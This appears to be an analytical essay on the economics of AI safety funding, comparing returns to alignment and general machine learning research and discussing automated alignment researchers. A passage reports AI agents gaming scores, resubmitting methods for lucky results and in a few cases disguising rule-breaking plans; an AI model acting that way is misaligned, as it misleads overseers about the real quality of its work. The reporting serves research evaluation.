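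The difference is partly because ETO didn't limit itself to three conferences and included subjects that the conference classification puts in other groups. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent clusters. The broad field ETO counted grew about fourfold in five years, while the number of conference papers on the safety of advanced AI grew elevenfold in four.

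Headcounts have grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Around 500 of them worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The technical workforce, which is closer to alignment research as defined here, doubled from 300 to 600.

The estimate comes from a list of organizations. Its author guessed how many people worked on safety at each one, based on its website, LinkedIn pages and publications. Readers thought several of the guesses were too low. One said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. Another noticed that each new edition had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current ones might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

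A curve fitted to the data shows technical staff growing 21 percent a year, but this estimate is probably also too low. The method counts each organization at its current headcount in every year since it was founded, which overstates the field's early size.

Between 2022 and 2025, the annual number of safety papers at the conferences rose more than fifteenfold, while the headcount of the technical workforce only doubled. The headcount probably leaves out a large part of the field that now works in university departments and company teams that don't call themselves safety organizations, since researchers are unlikely to have become nearly eight times as productive.

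### Money has grown faster than the workforce

Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, compiles figures for the other funders. Its count for Coefficient Giving is higher because it uses a different set of grants.

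| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

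The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Some money appears twice, because one funder may give to another. Some of the 2026 figures are also hard to verify. Longview's figure comes from hiring material it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants by November 2026.

Only part of this money pays for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found that Coefficient Giving funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is 7 percent of the $168 million it reports for the wider category, so dividing the wider figure by the number of alignment researchers would greatly overstate the funding per researcher.

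Governments spend less. The UK's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for its first round, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and ARIA, a British research agency, has a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. There is no reliable total for companies. Olson (2026) used a rough staffing estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* to argue that their investment in safety roles seems negligible compared with what they spend on making systems more powerful. But even a small share of their large budgets could exceed most philanthropic grants.

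Dividing the funders' totals by the headcount gives about $500,000 per person in 2025. If the workforce grew by 30 percent in 2026, the 2026 figure would be about $1.3 million. These estimates are crude because the headcount is probably too low and money committed in one year may pay for work in several. But they suggest funding is growing faster than the workforce.

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a group that pioneered work on control. The 2025 headcount lists 10 people at Redwood, which works out to more than $3.5 million a year for each of them. The grant makes sense only if the group grows much larger or spends a great deal on computing power. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to do both, and to raise salaries to compete for talent. Higher salaries may attract people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere,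 but part of the extra money will go to researchers who would have done the same work for less.

Much more money for AI safety could soon be available. TNW, a technology news site, cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have a combined $370 billion or so in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would match the total of the 2026 column.

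### What the growth would imply by itself

If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total effort so far, so estimates of that value depend heavily on how a funder measures the total.

If the technical workforce has grown steadily by 21 percent a year, its accumulated work has grown at the same rate. The next unit of work in 2025 would then be worth 56 percent of what it was worth in 2022. The conference papers give a different answer. The total since 2019 rose from 114 at the end of 2022 to 1,329 at the end of 2025, so the next paper would be worth about 9 percent as much. (Under the square-root law that fitted young disciplines in the nineteenth century, the figures would be 75 and 29 percent.)

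The same law implies that the return has fallen either by less than half or by more than 90 percent. To tell which, we need direct evidence about the projects that are still unfunded, as well as growth figures.

### The projects that just miss out

In May 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that most new money was held up by a shortage of people to vet grants. The grantmaker wrote that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

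The post was a job advertisement, which is a reason for some caution. A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also found its argument hard to believe. He said he could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million well, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. The fund had given part-time evaluators a month or two to allocate millions of dollars, and he asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that worked.

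The grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organization might still be short of money. It might be trying to rely less on one funder, have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for review. It might also be able to spend more in ways that would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for additional funding.

The return on extra money depends on which reason applies. If good groups are waiting in a queue, another donor who already knows them could achieve a lot by funding them now. If the groups fall below the standard, the best opportunities already have funding and an extra dollar does less. A funder would need to know how common each case was, but the grantmaker didn't say.

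If the main problem is the queue of grants awaiting review, an extra dollar may do more good paying a grantmaker than funding another grant. Suppose, as an invented example, that a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year and prevents a year's delay to $30 million of good grants. If the delay would have reduced the grants' value by a tenth, the hire preserves $3 million of value, ten times the cost. The benefit is smaller if the new grantmaker chooses worse grants than those already in the queue.

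*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published in October 2025, says that the organization can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Outside donors can support groups that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund, and groups benefit from having several backers. If this is right, the marginal return differs between donors, and a small donor's dollar can be worth several of the largest funder's. But this is Coefficient Giving's estimate of its own recommendations, and it appears in an appeal for donors.

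Funding rounds provide some less subjective evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reports the results of the Alignment Project's first round, and Manifund gives figures for two much smaller rounds.

| Round | Applications | Passed a quality check | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | more than 800 | 101 | 60 |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 91 | 33 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | more than 100 | not given | 8 |

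Each round funded fewer than one in twelve applications. That rate alone is weak evidence about returns, because a round could reject 95 percent of its applications for having no promise. Applications also take little effort to write, and people send the same proposal to several funders. One new fund imports applications from three others.

In two funding rounds, returns apparently hadn't collapsed just below the funding cutoff. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 projects, but the round had only $1 million, enough for 33 at an average of about $30,000. If all 33 were among those endorsed, another 58 were endorsed but unfunded, and funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of the 101 proposals it had shortlisted, though some of these may have looked worse after closer review.

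Some funders have also spent more than they planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63 million. A second donor had joined, but the first donor's share alone was $34 million, above the expected range. Evaluators may have found more good projects than they expected, or the donors may have lowered their standards because they had more money or felt more urgency. The totals fit either explanation. Many of the fund's grants also go to policy work rather than alignment research.

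### Paying for new researchers

If money is plentiful and researchers are scarce, training programs should be one of the better things to buy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built models of the cost-effectiveness of its own programs, using quality-adjusted research years as the unit. A year of work counts for more if the researcher is more productive or the subject is more relevant. A simplified version is:

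research years gained = participants × extra chance of a career in the field × years worked × quality weight

In a hypothetical example, a $1 million program makes each of its 50 participants 10 percentage points more likely to work on alignment. Those who join the field stay for five years, and each year of their work is given a weight of 0.5. The program therefore adds 12.5 weighted research years at $80,000 each, excluding salaries. If the program raises each participant's chance by only 2 points, because most of those who join would have done so anyway, it adds 2.5 weighted years at $400,000 each.

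Mentoring also takes experienced researchers' time. If ten of them, each with a weight of 1, give up a fifth of a year, they lose two research years in total. That hardly matters in the first case but leaves a net gain of only half a year in the second.

The value of programs that train alignment researchers depends mainly on what participants would otherwise have done. As alignment becomes better known, more people may enter the field without help, which makes a program less likely to be the reason someone joins. But the field also has more people who can mentor, so programs can take more students without taking more time from the same few experts.

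Some evidence suggests that mentoring produces research. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, has the most safety papers of any organization in the conference classification, with 48 to Google DeepMind's 42. The comparison favors MATS, because a paper could count toward its total even if the program appeared only in the acknowledgments. It also doesn't show whether the same people would have written similar papers elsewhere.

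### Have the easy results gone?

One argument that returns have dropped is that the field is now crowded. Interpretability alone has produced 657 conference papers, and several groups are likely to be working on any obvious question. The researchers who built the classification concluded that funders should now improve the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work rather than only adding papers and people.

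A more pessimistic argument is that growth could damage existing work. In a debate over government funding, one alignment researcher predicted that a huge injection of money would attract projects that had little to do with solving the problem, and that these would soon make up over 90 percent of the field. The people running them would then review papers, train newcomers and advise funders, making useful work harder to find and fund. He pointed to cancer research, where much money has gone into work that fails in clinical trials. Those trials do eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no such test for systems that don't exist yet.

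Others in the debate replied that machine learning is a huge field with a lot of public funding and still makes progress. Researchers can quickly test whether a method works, and the top conferences reject about three quarters of submissions. That seems a good answer for subjects like jailbreaks, where anyone can test a defense. It is weaker for the theoretical parts of alignment, where crowding is also harder to detect because nobody can easily tell which papers matter.

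The case that returns have held up relies on the field having changed as it grew. Adversarial robustness was the field's largest subject from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on monitoring, scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities began from almost nothing. The logarithmic models assume a fairly stable list of problems, but more capable AI models have added new problems, some of which were probably easy. Researchers can now run experiments on how an AI agent might deceive its users, which they could only speculate about in 2019.

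Some subjects also still have very few papers. Interpretability has 73 times as many papers as control, so if the two were equally important and returns were logarithmic within each, the next paper on control would be worth 73 times as much as the next one on interpretability. This exaggerates the difference, since researchers publish much of their work on control outside the main conferences and Redwood now has a very large grant for it. But an average for the whole field can still mislead, because a funder who adds to the most popular subjects may get much lower returns than one who looks for neglected ones.

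It is also too early to judge recent funding by its results. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions built from 323 documented events, finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years. Dividing the number of papers published in 2026 by that year's grant funding would therefore be meaningless.

An extra dollar spent on the crowded subjects probably buys less than it did in 2022. But some endorsed proposals still lack funding and some subjects are neglected, so returns across the whole field have probably not fallen by anything like the 90 percent that the paper count implies.

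### Automated alignment researchers

The price of research labor is also changing, because AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. People will face a similar problem if they need to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

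They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing power.

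The methods worked less well outside the original setting. One of the agents' best methods worked on new mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, for example, they found that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the problem of supervision.

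*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a wider range of problems in August. It covered ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It then saw its score and tried again.

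For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, which rewarded methods that worked on every benchmark. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 percent on another would have an ordinary average of 42.5 percent but a geometric mean of only 20 percent. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

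For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they also reduced the failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent.

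The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the human ideas were easy to beat there.

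An agent was still much cheaper than a researcher, costing about $4 an hour to run compared with $150. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the graphics processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated test of the ten failures. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The agents needed only about 2,400 training examples, but they targeted the same ten failures that the test measured. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

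Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules.

### What cheap AI labor changes

At these prices, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours of a researcher's time or 250,000 hours of an agent's, before the cost of computing power. The agent hours won't produce 37 times as much progress, because agents running on the same model tend to have the same ideas. For example, 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy relied on training the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, although giving each agent a different direction had helped in the April experiment.

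The work that agents can't do also limits the savings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $100,000, of which $60,000 pays for designing and running experiments and $40,000 for choosing the problem, building the tests and checking the results. If agents do the experimental work for a tenth of the price, the project costs $46,000, so the same budget pays for about 2.2 times as many projects. Even if the agents were free, the budget would pay for only 2.5 times as many.

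Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. This changes which grants are worth making. Paying a junior researcher to reduce sycophancy on a standard benchmark looks like poor value when a team of agents can try dozens of methods for about $1,000. It looks better to pay an expert to build a reliable test for a failure that nobody can yet measure, because any work agents do on that failure depends on having such a test.

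Many of the hardest problems in alignment may never have a clear test of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of the research involve judgments that people find hard to check. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and produce a convincing case that a dangerous system is safe. If a developer relied on that case, the research would have a negative return even if it cost very little.

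## Whose returns fall faster as both fields grow?

Alignment research has become more crowded since 2022, and the average machine learning researcher adds less to the technology's growth than before. A funder choosing between the two fields needs to know which one's returns are falling faster. The commenter who predicted in 2020 that returns to general academia would diminish much faster had no data, but sketched a model of how research fields grow.

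### A field that branches

A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* distinguished work on a particular problem from work that improves the wider field. The second kind produces basic models, general tools and good research habits, and makes the subject easier to learn. This helps with any related problem, so the commenter gave general research part of the credit for an eventual solution to alignment. But a field is unlikely to solve a hard problem it isn't focusing on, so somebody still has to work on alignment directly.

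As the field grows, it branches into new directions. Most of them lead away from any given problem, and progress slows in the directions the field neglects. The commenter thought that enough investment in the field would eventually solve every problem, but that unfocused effort would become less and less efficient at solving a specific one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 researchers spread evenly over 10 subjects, one of which is close to alignment. The field then grows to 10,000 researchers, spread evenly over 50 subjects, and still only one is close to alignment. The number of people working near alignment doubles, from 100 to 200, but their share of the field falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. Their share would have stayed at 10 percent if the field had grown tenfold without adding subjects.

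The commenter concluded that past machine learning research had contributed significantly to alignment, but that funders should discount future research more and more heavily unless the field begins to focus on alignment or something close to it. If 2,000 of the 10,000 researchers in the example chose the subject near alignment, its share would rise to 20 percent. The commenter wasn't sure how to model a field's focus or the faster progress around it, or how likely AI researchers were to focus on anything close enough to alignment.

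### If general research can replace alignment research

The prediction also depends on how the two kinds of research combine. The simplest possibility is that they are substitutes, so that enough general research could do the job of alignment research. As an illustration, suppose that returns are logarithmic:

progress = k × log(A + σG)

A is the total amount of alignment research so far, G is the total for general research, and k is a constant. σ (sigma) is the relevance share of general research. If σ is 0.01, a hundred units of general research do as much as one unit of alignment research.

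One more unit of alignment research adds k ÷ (A + σG), and one more unit of general research adds kσ ÷ (A + σG). Dividing the second by the first gives:

general research's marginal return ÷ alignment's marginal return = σ

Growth in either field lowers both returns by the same percentage, because both kinds of research use up the same supply of easy problems. Even if alignment research grew a hundredfold while general research stood still, the funder's choice between them would not change. This holds for any curve that depends only on A + σG, logarithmic or not.

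If the two are substitutes, the claim that general returns fall faster means that σ is falling. Branching would lower σ. In the invented example, work near alignment only doubles when the field grows tenfold, so σ falls to a fifth of its earlier value. If the same pattern held for smaller increases, a fourfold increase in general research would reduce σ to about 38 percent.

### If each kind of research needs the other

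However, the commenter says that a well-developed field helps with a nearby problem but can't solve it alone. This suggests that the two kinds of research are complements rather than substitutes, meaning each makes the other more productive.

Another comment on the same post supports this view. The commenter describes science as a network in which each result depends on earlier ones, and asks how much a group focused on alignment can achieve with the results available today. The commenter gives the example of the Wright brothers, who wouldn't have had much to say about making a modern jet safe. By this argument, some alignment research has to wait until general research has produced the systems it will apply to.

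A simple formula for complements is:

progress = A^a × G^b

The exponents a and b are positive numbers below 1 that set how much each kind of research matters. Without any research of one kind, there is no progress, however much there is of the other. The ratio of the marginal returns is now:

alignment's marginal return ÷ general research's marginal return = aG ÷ (bA)

This ratio falls whenever alignment research grows faster than general research. The next table shows an illustrative case in which a and b are both 0.5, alignment research grows tenfold, and general research doubles.

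| | Alignment research | General research | Progress | Gain from one more unit of alignment research | Gain from one more unit of general research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| After | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4,472 | 2.2 | 0.11 |

A unit of alignment research is worth 100 units of general research at first, but only 20 after both fields grow. The return to general research more than doubles, even though that field is larger, because many more alignment researchers can now use its results.

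If branching makes the useful part of general research grow more slowly than the field, as in the earlier example, b is smaller. A smaller b lowers the return to general research at every size, but the ratio still moves against whichever field grows faster.

Real research probably lies somewhere between the two formulas. Economists describe the range with the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the standard version:

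alignment's marginal return ÷ general research's marginal return = c × (G ÷ A)^(1/e)

Here c is a constant. When e is 1, this gives the complements formula above. When e is very large, the exponent is close to zero, so the sizes of the fields have almost no effect on alignment's relative return. If G ÷ A falls to a ninth of its earlier value, alignment's relative return also falls to a ninth when e is 1, but only to a third when e is 2.

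The elasticity also depends on which alignment research the funder is considering. The commenter under Leech's post who worked with radiology clinics complained that dedicated researchers had moved away from agent foundations and toward making existing kinds of models safe, while companies and universities were putting many people on the same work. Safety-funded work on making image classifiers more robust is a close substitute for general robustness research. A theory of what it means for a system to be aligned has no obvious substitute, and formal methods from general research may be useless for alignment without such a theory.

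### What the conference counts imply

The classification of papers at the three main machine learning conferences gives growth rates for both fields. The figures in the next table are calculated from the published counts. "Other papers" are all accepted papers outside the safety group, and the last column shows how far the complements ratio moves toward general research.

| Period | Growth in safety papers | Growth in other papers | Shift toward general research |
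|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2026 | 111-fold | 4.1-fold | 27-fold |
| 2019 to 2025 | 83-fold | 4.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 2023 to 2026 | 9.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Running total since 2019, from the end of 2023 to 2026 | 10.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold |

The counts are consistent with either field's return having fallen faster, depending on how the two kinds of research combine. If they are complements, alignment's return has fallen much faster, but if they are substitutes, the counts can't be used to compare returns unless σ has changed. With the invented rate of branching, a 4.1-fold increase in general research would have cut its relative return to about 37 percent of its 2019 level.

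The 27-fold figure is the least reliable in the table. It starts from nine safety papers in 2019, so if the classifier had missed another nine that year, the shift would be about 14-fold. The 2026 count also lacks NeurIPS, the third conference, but this matters less because the safety share has been similar at all three and the omission lowers the counts for both groups. The comparison from 2023 starts from 101 papers, so a few mistakes would change it less.

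Both formulas also require the total research so far, while the first three rows compare single years. The last row uses running totals, but only from 2019. Adding machine learning's decades of earlier work would make general research's growth look smaller and the shift larger. Counting alignment researchers' earlier work, much of it outside these conferences, would make the shift smaller.

A more serious problem is that A and G stand for research effort, while papers are its output. Measuring alignment by people instead of papers can reverse the result. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the technical workforce doubled between 2022 and 2025, while conference papers outside safety grew 2.3-fold. By that measure, the complements ratio would have moved about 16 percent in alignment's favor. Safety papers grew 15.5-fold over the same period, which would have moved it 6.7-fold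 the other way. The headcount is probably too low, and comparing people in one field with papers in the other is far from ideal. Still, the direction of the change depends on how effort is measured, and nobody has measured it well.

It is also unclear whether alignment will keep growing faster. One reader of the headcount thought its curves had started to level off in 2025. The author replied that it was only September, so the data didn't include organizations founded later that year. If alignment's growth levels off while general research keeps expanding, the complements ratio will start moving back toward alignment.

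These are changes in the ratio, and alignment research started with a much higher return per paper. There were 299 other papers for each safety paper in 2019, and 11 in 2026. If a and b are equal, one more safety paper is still worth 11 times as much as one more paper of another kind. General research would have the higher return per paper only if b were more than 11 times a.

### Has alignment become a focus of machine learning?

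The commenter's prediction has an exception for a problem that becomes a focus of its field, and Leech expected this to happen to alignment. He thought ordinary academic incentives, such as prestige and a tendency to follow leading researchers' agendas, could make universities' work on alignment far larger than the dedicated field's. A commenter agreed about the trend but thought industry might take up the problem while academia never did.

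There is also a commercial reason to expect it, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel illustrates with a house-cleaning robot. If engineers reward the robot only for removing dust, it might throw away dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion for the dust inside. Nobody would buy it, so a company has to find a way to give it the right goals before it can sell the robot.

*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) predicted that academia's share of safety research would grow. It argued that most people who decide to work on safety would come from universities, because most researchers are there, and that most new funders would pay for academic-style research because that is the norm. The evidence at the time was slight. At the University of Amsterdam, one faculty member wanted to design a course that covered scalable oversight, and four others had started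 reading about the risks.

The prediction has held up well so far. Safety papers rose from 1.5 percent of the conference total in 2023 to 8.3 percent in 2026, and most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organizations. Safety is still a small part of machine learning, but researchers no longer ignore it.

By the definitions used here, a professor who starts working on alignment is no longer doing general research, so the change adds to A and doesn't directly raise σ. It does matter to a funder who gives a university department money without restrictions, because some of that money now goes to alignment. The value of such a grant, as a fraction of the value of the same amount of dedicated alignment research, is:

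value of an unrestricted grant = s × q + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is the share of the department's research that is about safety, and q is the value of that research compared with dedicated work. In the next table, s matches the conference shares except where noted, and σ falls from 0.36 percent to 0.13 percent because of branching. The values of q and σ are invented.

| Assumption | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
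| Growth is real and q is 20% | 0.43% | 1.8% |
| As above, but half of the 2026 share already existed in 2019 under other labels | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Growth is real but q is only 2% | 0.37% | 0.29% |

In the first case, the growing interest in safety far outweighs the effect of branching, and the value of an unrestricted grant relative to a dedicated one rises about fourfold. Relabeling reduces the increase to about 1.5-fold. If the new papers have little to do with the hard parts of alignment, the relative value of the unrestricted grant falls, as the commenter originally predicted.

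Some of the growth in safety papers is probably relabeling. The number rose from 101 to 370 between 2023 and 2024, which is too fast for new doctoral students to explain, so established researchers must have changed either their subject or how they described it. A funder benefits from the researchers who really switched, since they brought years of training with them, but gains nothing from those who only relabeled their work.

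The more worrying possibility is that q is low. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that serious conferences rarely accept a paper unless it shows that something works or explains a known phenomenon. The commenter therefore expected new money to go to problems such as stopping chatbots from giving bomb-making instructions, and couldn't imagine a student publishing enough to complete a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with everyone's interests.

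The subjects of the papers fit this forecast fairly well. Critch also expected agent foundations to remain neglected through 2030. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, and safeguards account for 783 of the 2,328 safety papers, about a third, while scheming and deception, agent foundations, and control account for 70, or 3 percent. Counting conference papers exaggerates the contrast, though, because alignment researchers publish much of their work elsewhere.

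Interpretability, the largest subject, is harder to classify. Researchers could use it to check whether a model is deceiving them, but many interpretability papers may produce only plausible-looking explanations.

An even more pessimistic commenter on the 2023 post expected most academic safety research to be flawed and focused on the near term, but thought 0.05 percent of it could still prove "absolutely critical" because academia has so many people. That would be about one of the 2,328 papers. If that paper were worth 400 ordinary pieces of dedicated work, q would be about 17 percent even if all the others were worthless. A funder can't tell from the average paper whether such a paper exists, and a grant to a random department would be very unlikely to fund it.

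The exception looks partly true. Machine learning researchers have begun to focus on the parts of alignment they can test on existing models, and unrestricted money probably buys more of that work now than it did in 2019. There is much less evidence that they are focusing on control or agent foundations, where the commenter's expectation that returns to general research will fall still seems reasonable.

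Dedicated researchers could try to change this by defining problems more clearly. Some have proposed that these researchers build alignment's equivalent of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that gave computer vision researchers a common contest, and leave academics to find the winning method. But clear definitions may not be enough. Mechanistic interpretability already had fairly well-defined problems, and researchers outside universities still made much of the early progress on them.

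### Observations that would separate the cases

The two formulas give opposite predictions about how advances in general research affect what the next alignment researcher achieves. If the two fields are substitutes, that researcher achieves less, because general research has already solved some of the easier problems, but if they are complements, the researcher achieves more.

Capable language models made experiments on deception possible, which is some evidence that general and alignment research are complements. But the same models brought new problems, so it is hard to say how much closer the field came to a solution. A better test would compare what researchers could achieve on a fixed alignment task, such as reducing sycophancy on a particular benchmark, with the general tools of different years. If newer tools make an extra hour of alignment work more productive, general and alignment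 research are complements for that task.

Citations could show whether σ is falling, if we measure the share of each year's general papers that alignment researchers cite within three years and adjust for the growing number of alignment papers. Under the branching model, this share should fall as machine learning expands. Citations are a crude measure, because researchers often cite papers they hardly used and rarely cite the software they use every day. They also depend on whether the two groups read each other's work, so poor communication could make σ look low even when the relevant results exist. Transformer describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and the 2023 post advises them to put their best ideas into papers because academics mostly don't read their forums.

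The conference data could help detect relabeling. If the reliability and ethics groups shrank as a share of the total while safety grew, authors may simply have switched to the safety group. Comparing each author's safety papers with their earlier work would be more convincing, since a researcher who relabeled would be using much the same methods on much the same problems.

The classification also scores each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety. A falling average would suggest that growth is making the typical paper less relevant to safety. If the average held steady while subjects that companies have little reason to fund grew rapidly, that would be good evidence that machine learning researchers have taken up alignment, and not only the parts that make products easier to sell.

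## Does funding general machine learning research also bring the risks forward?

General research may do harm by bringing powerful AI systems closer, which the comparison of the two fields' growth leaves out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies pay attention to the order in which technologies arrive, trying to speed up those that reduce a risk and slow down those that increase it. This idea is called differential technological development. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of climate change, where getting low-emission technologies sooner limits the damage.

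By this standard, a grant that advances alignment can still leave the world less safe if it does more to advance the capabilities that make alignment urgent.

### The net return

The harm enters the calculation as a cost:

net return = spillover − cost of capability acceleration

In the invented example from the start, the next $1 million produced 0.1 units of progress on alignment if it went to general research and 4 units if it went to alignment research. The table below subtracts the same amount from each to account for the harm of bringing the risks forward.

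| Acceleration cost per $1 million | Net return to general research | Net return to alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.05 units | 0.05 | 3.95 |
| 0.1 units | 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.15 units | −0.05 | 3.85 |

Subtracting 0.15 units for harm makes general research harmful overall, because its spillover is worth less than that. The same subtraction reduces the return to alignment research by less than 4 percent.

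The cost has to be in the same units as the benefit. One way to do this is to count the work that alignment researchers lose. If AGI arrives a day earlier, they have one day less to prepare, so:

acceleration cost = time brought forward × alignment research done per unit of time just before AGI

This leaves out other losses, such as the time governments would have had to write rules.

### How much could a grant speed up AI?

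Most general research aims to make systems perform better. Leech conceded that one more academic would probably boost capabilities more than alignment. Useful methods also spread beyond their original subject. Dropout, batch normalization and residual connections came out of research on classifying images, and engineers now use them in many other kinds of neural network.

Academics publish their results, so every company can apply them, with far more computing power than the university had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a published method that cut everyone's training costs by 1 percent would be worth about three days of growth in computing power. Most papers probably achieve far less, but a funder can't tell in advance which will be the exceptions.

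Grants also train students, who may take their skills to AI companies, though perhaps less often than they used to. According to an unofficial summary of the same *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates went into academia instead of industry. They could still move to industry later, or teach students who go there.

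One argument that funding academic research does little to bring the risks forward is that universities now do little of the most advanced work. Stanford HAI reports that companies account for over 90 percent of notable AI models. But that share is a poor measure of where the ideas come from. Leech cited an estimate that university researchers had produced perhaps 80 percent of the insights behind the AI capabilities of around 2020. If companies still build on academic ideas to anything like that extent, academia influences capabilities much more than its share of models suggests.

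A typical grant is also tiny compared with what companies spend. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) guessed that AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. A $1 million grant is 0.0005 percent of the lower figure. The growth in computing power suggests that companies have spent much more since.

Companies would also make many of the same discoveries themselves. Suppose a grant lets a university group publish an improvement a year before a company would have found it. If AGI is more than a year away, everyone would have the improvement before AGI anyway, so the grant brings AGI forward only through what people build on the improvement during that year. But the same reasoning shrinks the spillover to alignment research, because alignment researchers would also have had the improvement a year later without the grant.

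Obsolescence also limits how much either general research or safety work affects later risks. Hardly anyone now uses the language-processing methods developed before 2018. A 2015 grant to develop one of them probably did little to make today's systems arrive sooner, and a safety technique designed for that method would have become obsolete just as quickly. The people trained through the grant may have had a more lasting effect, good or bad.

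### The dispute over human feedback

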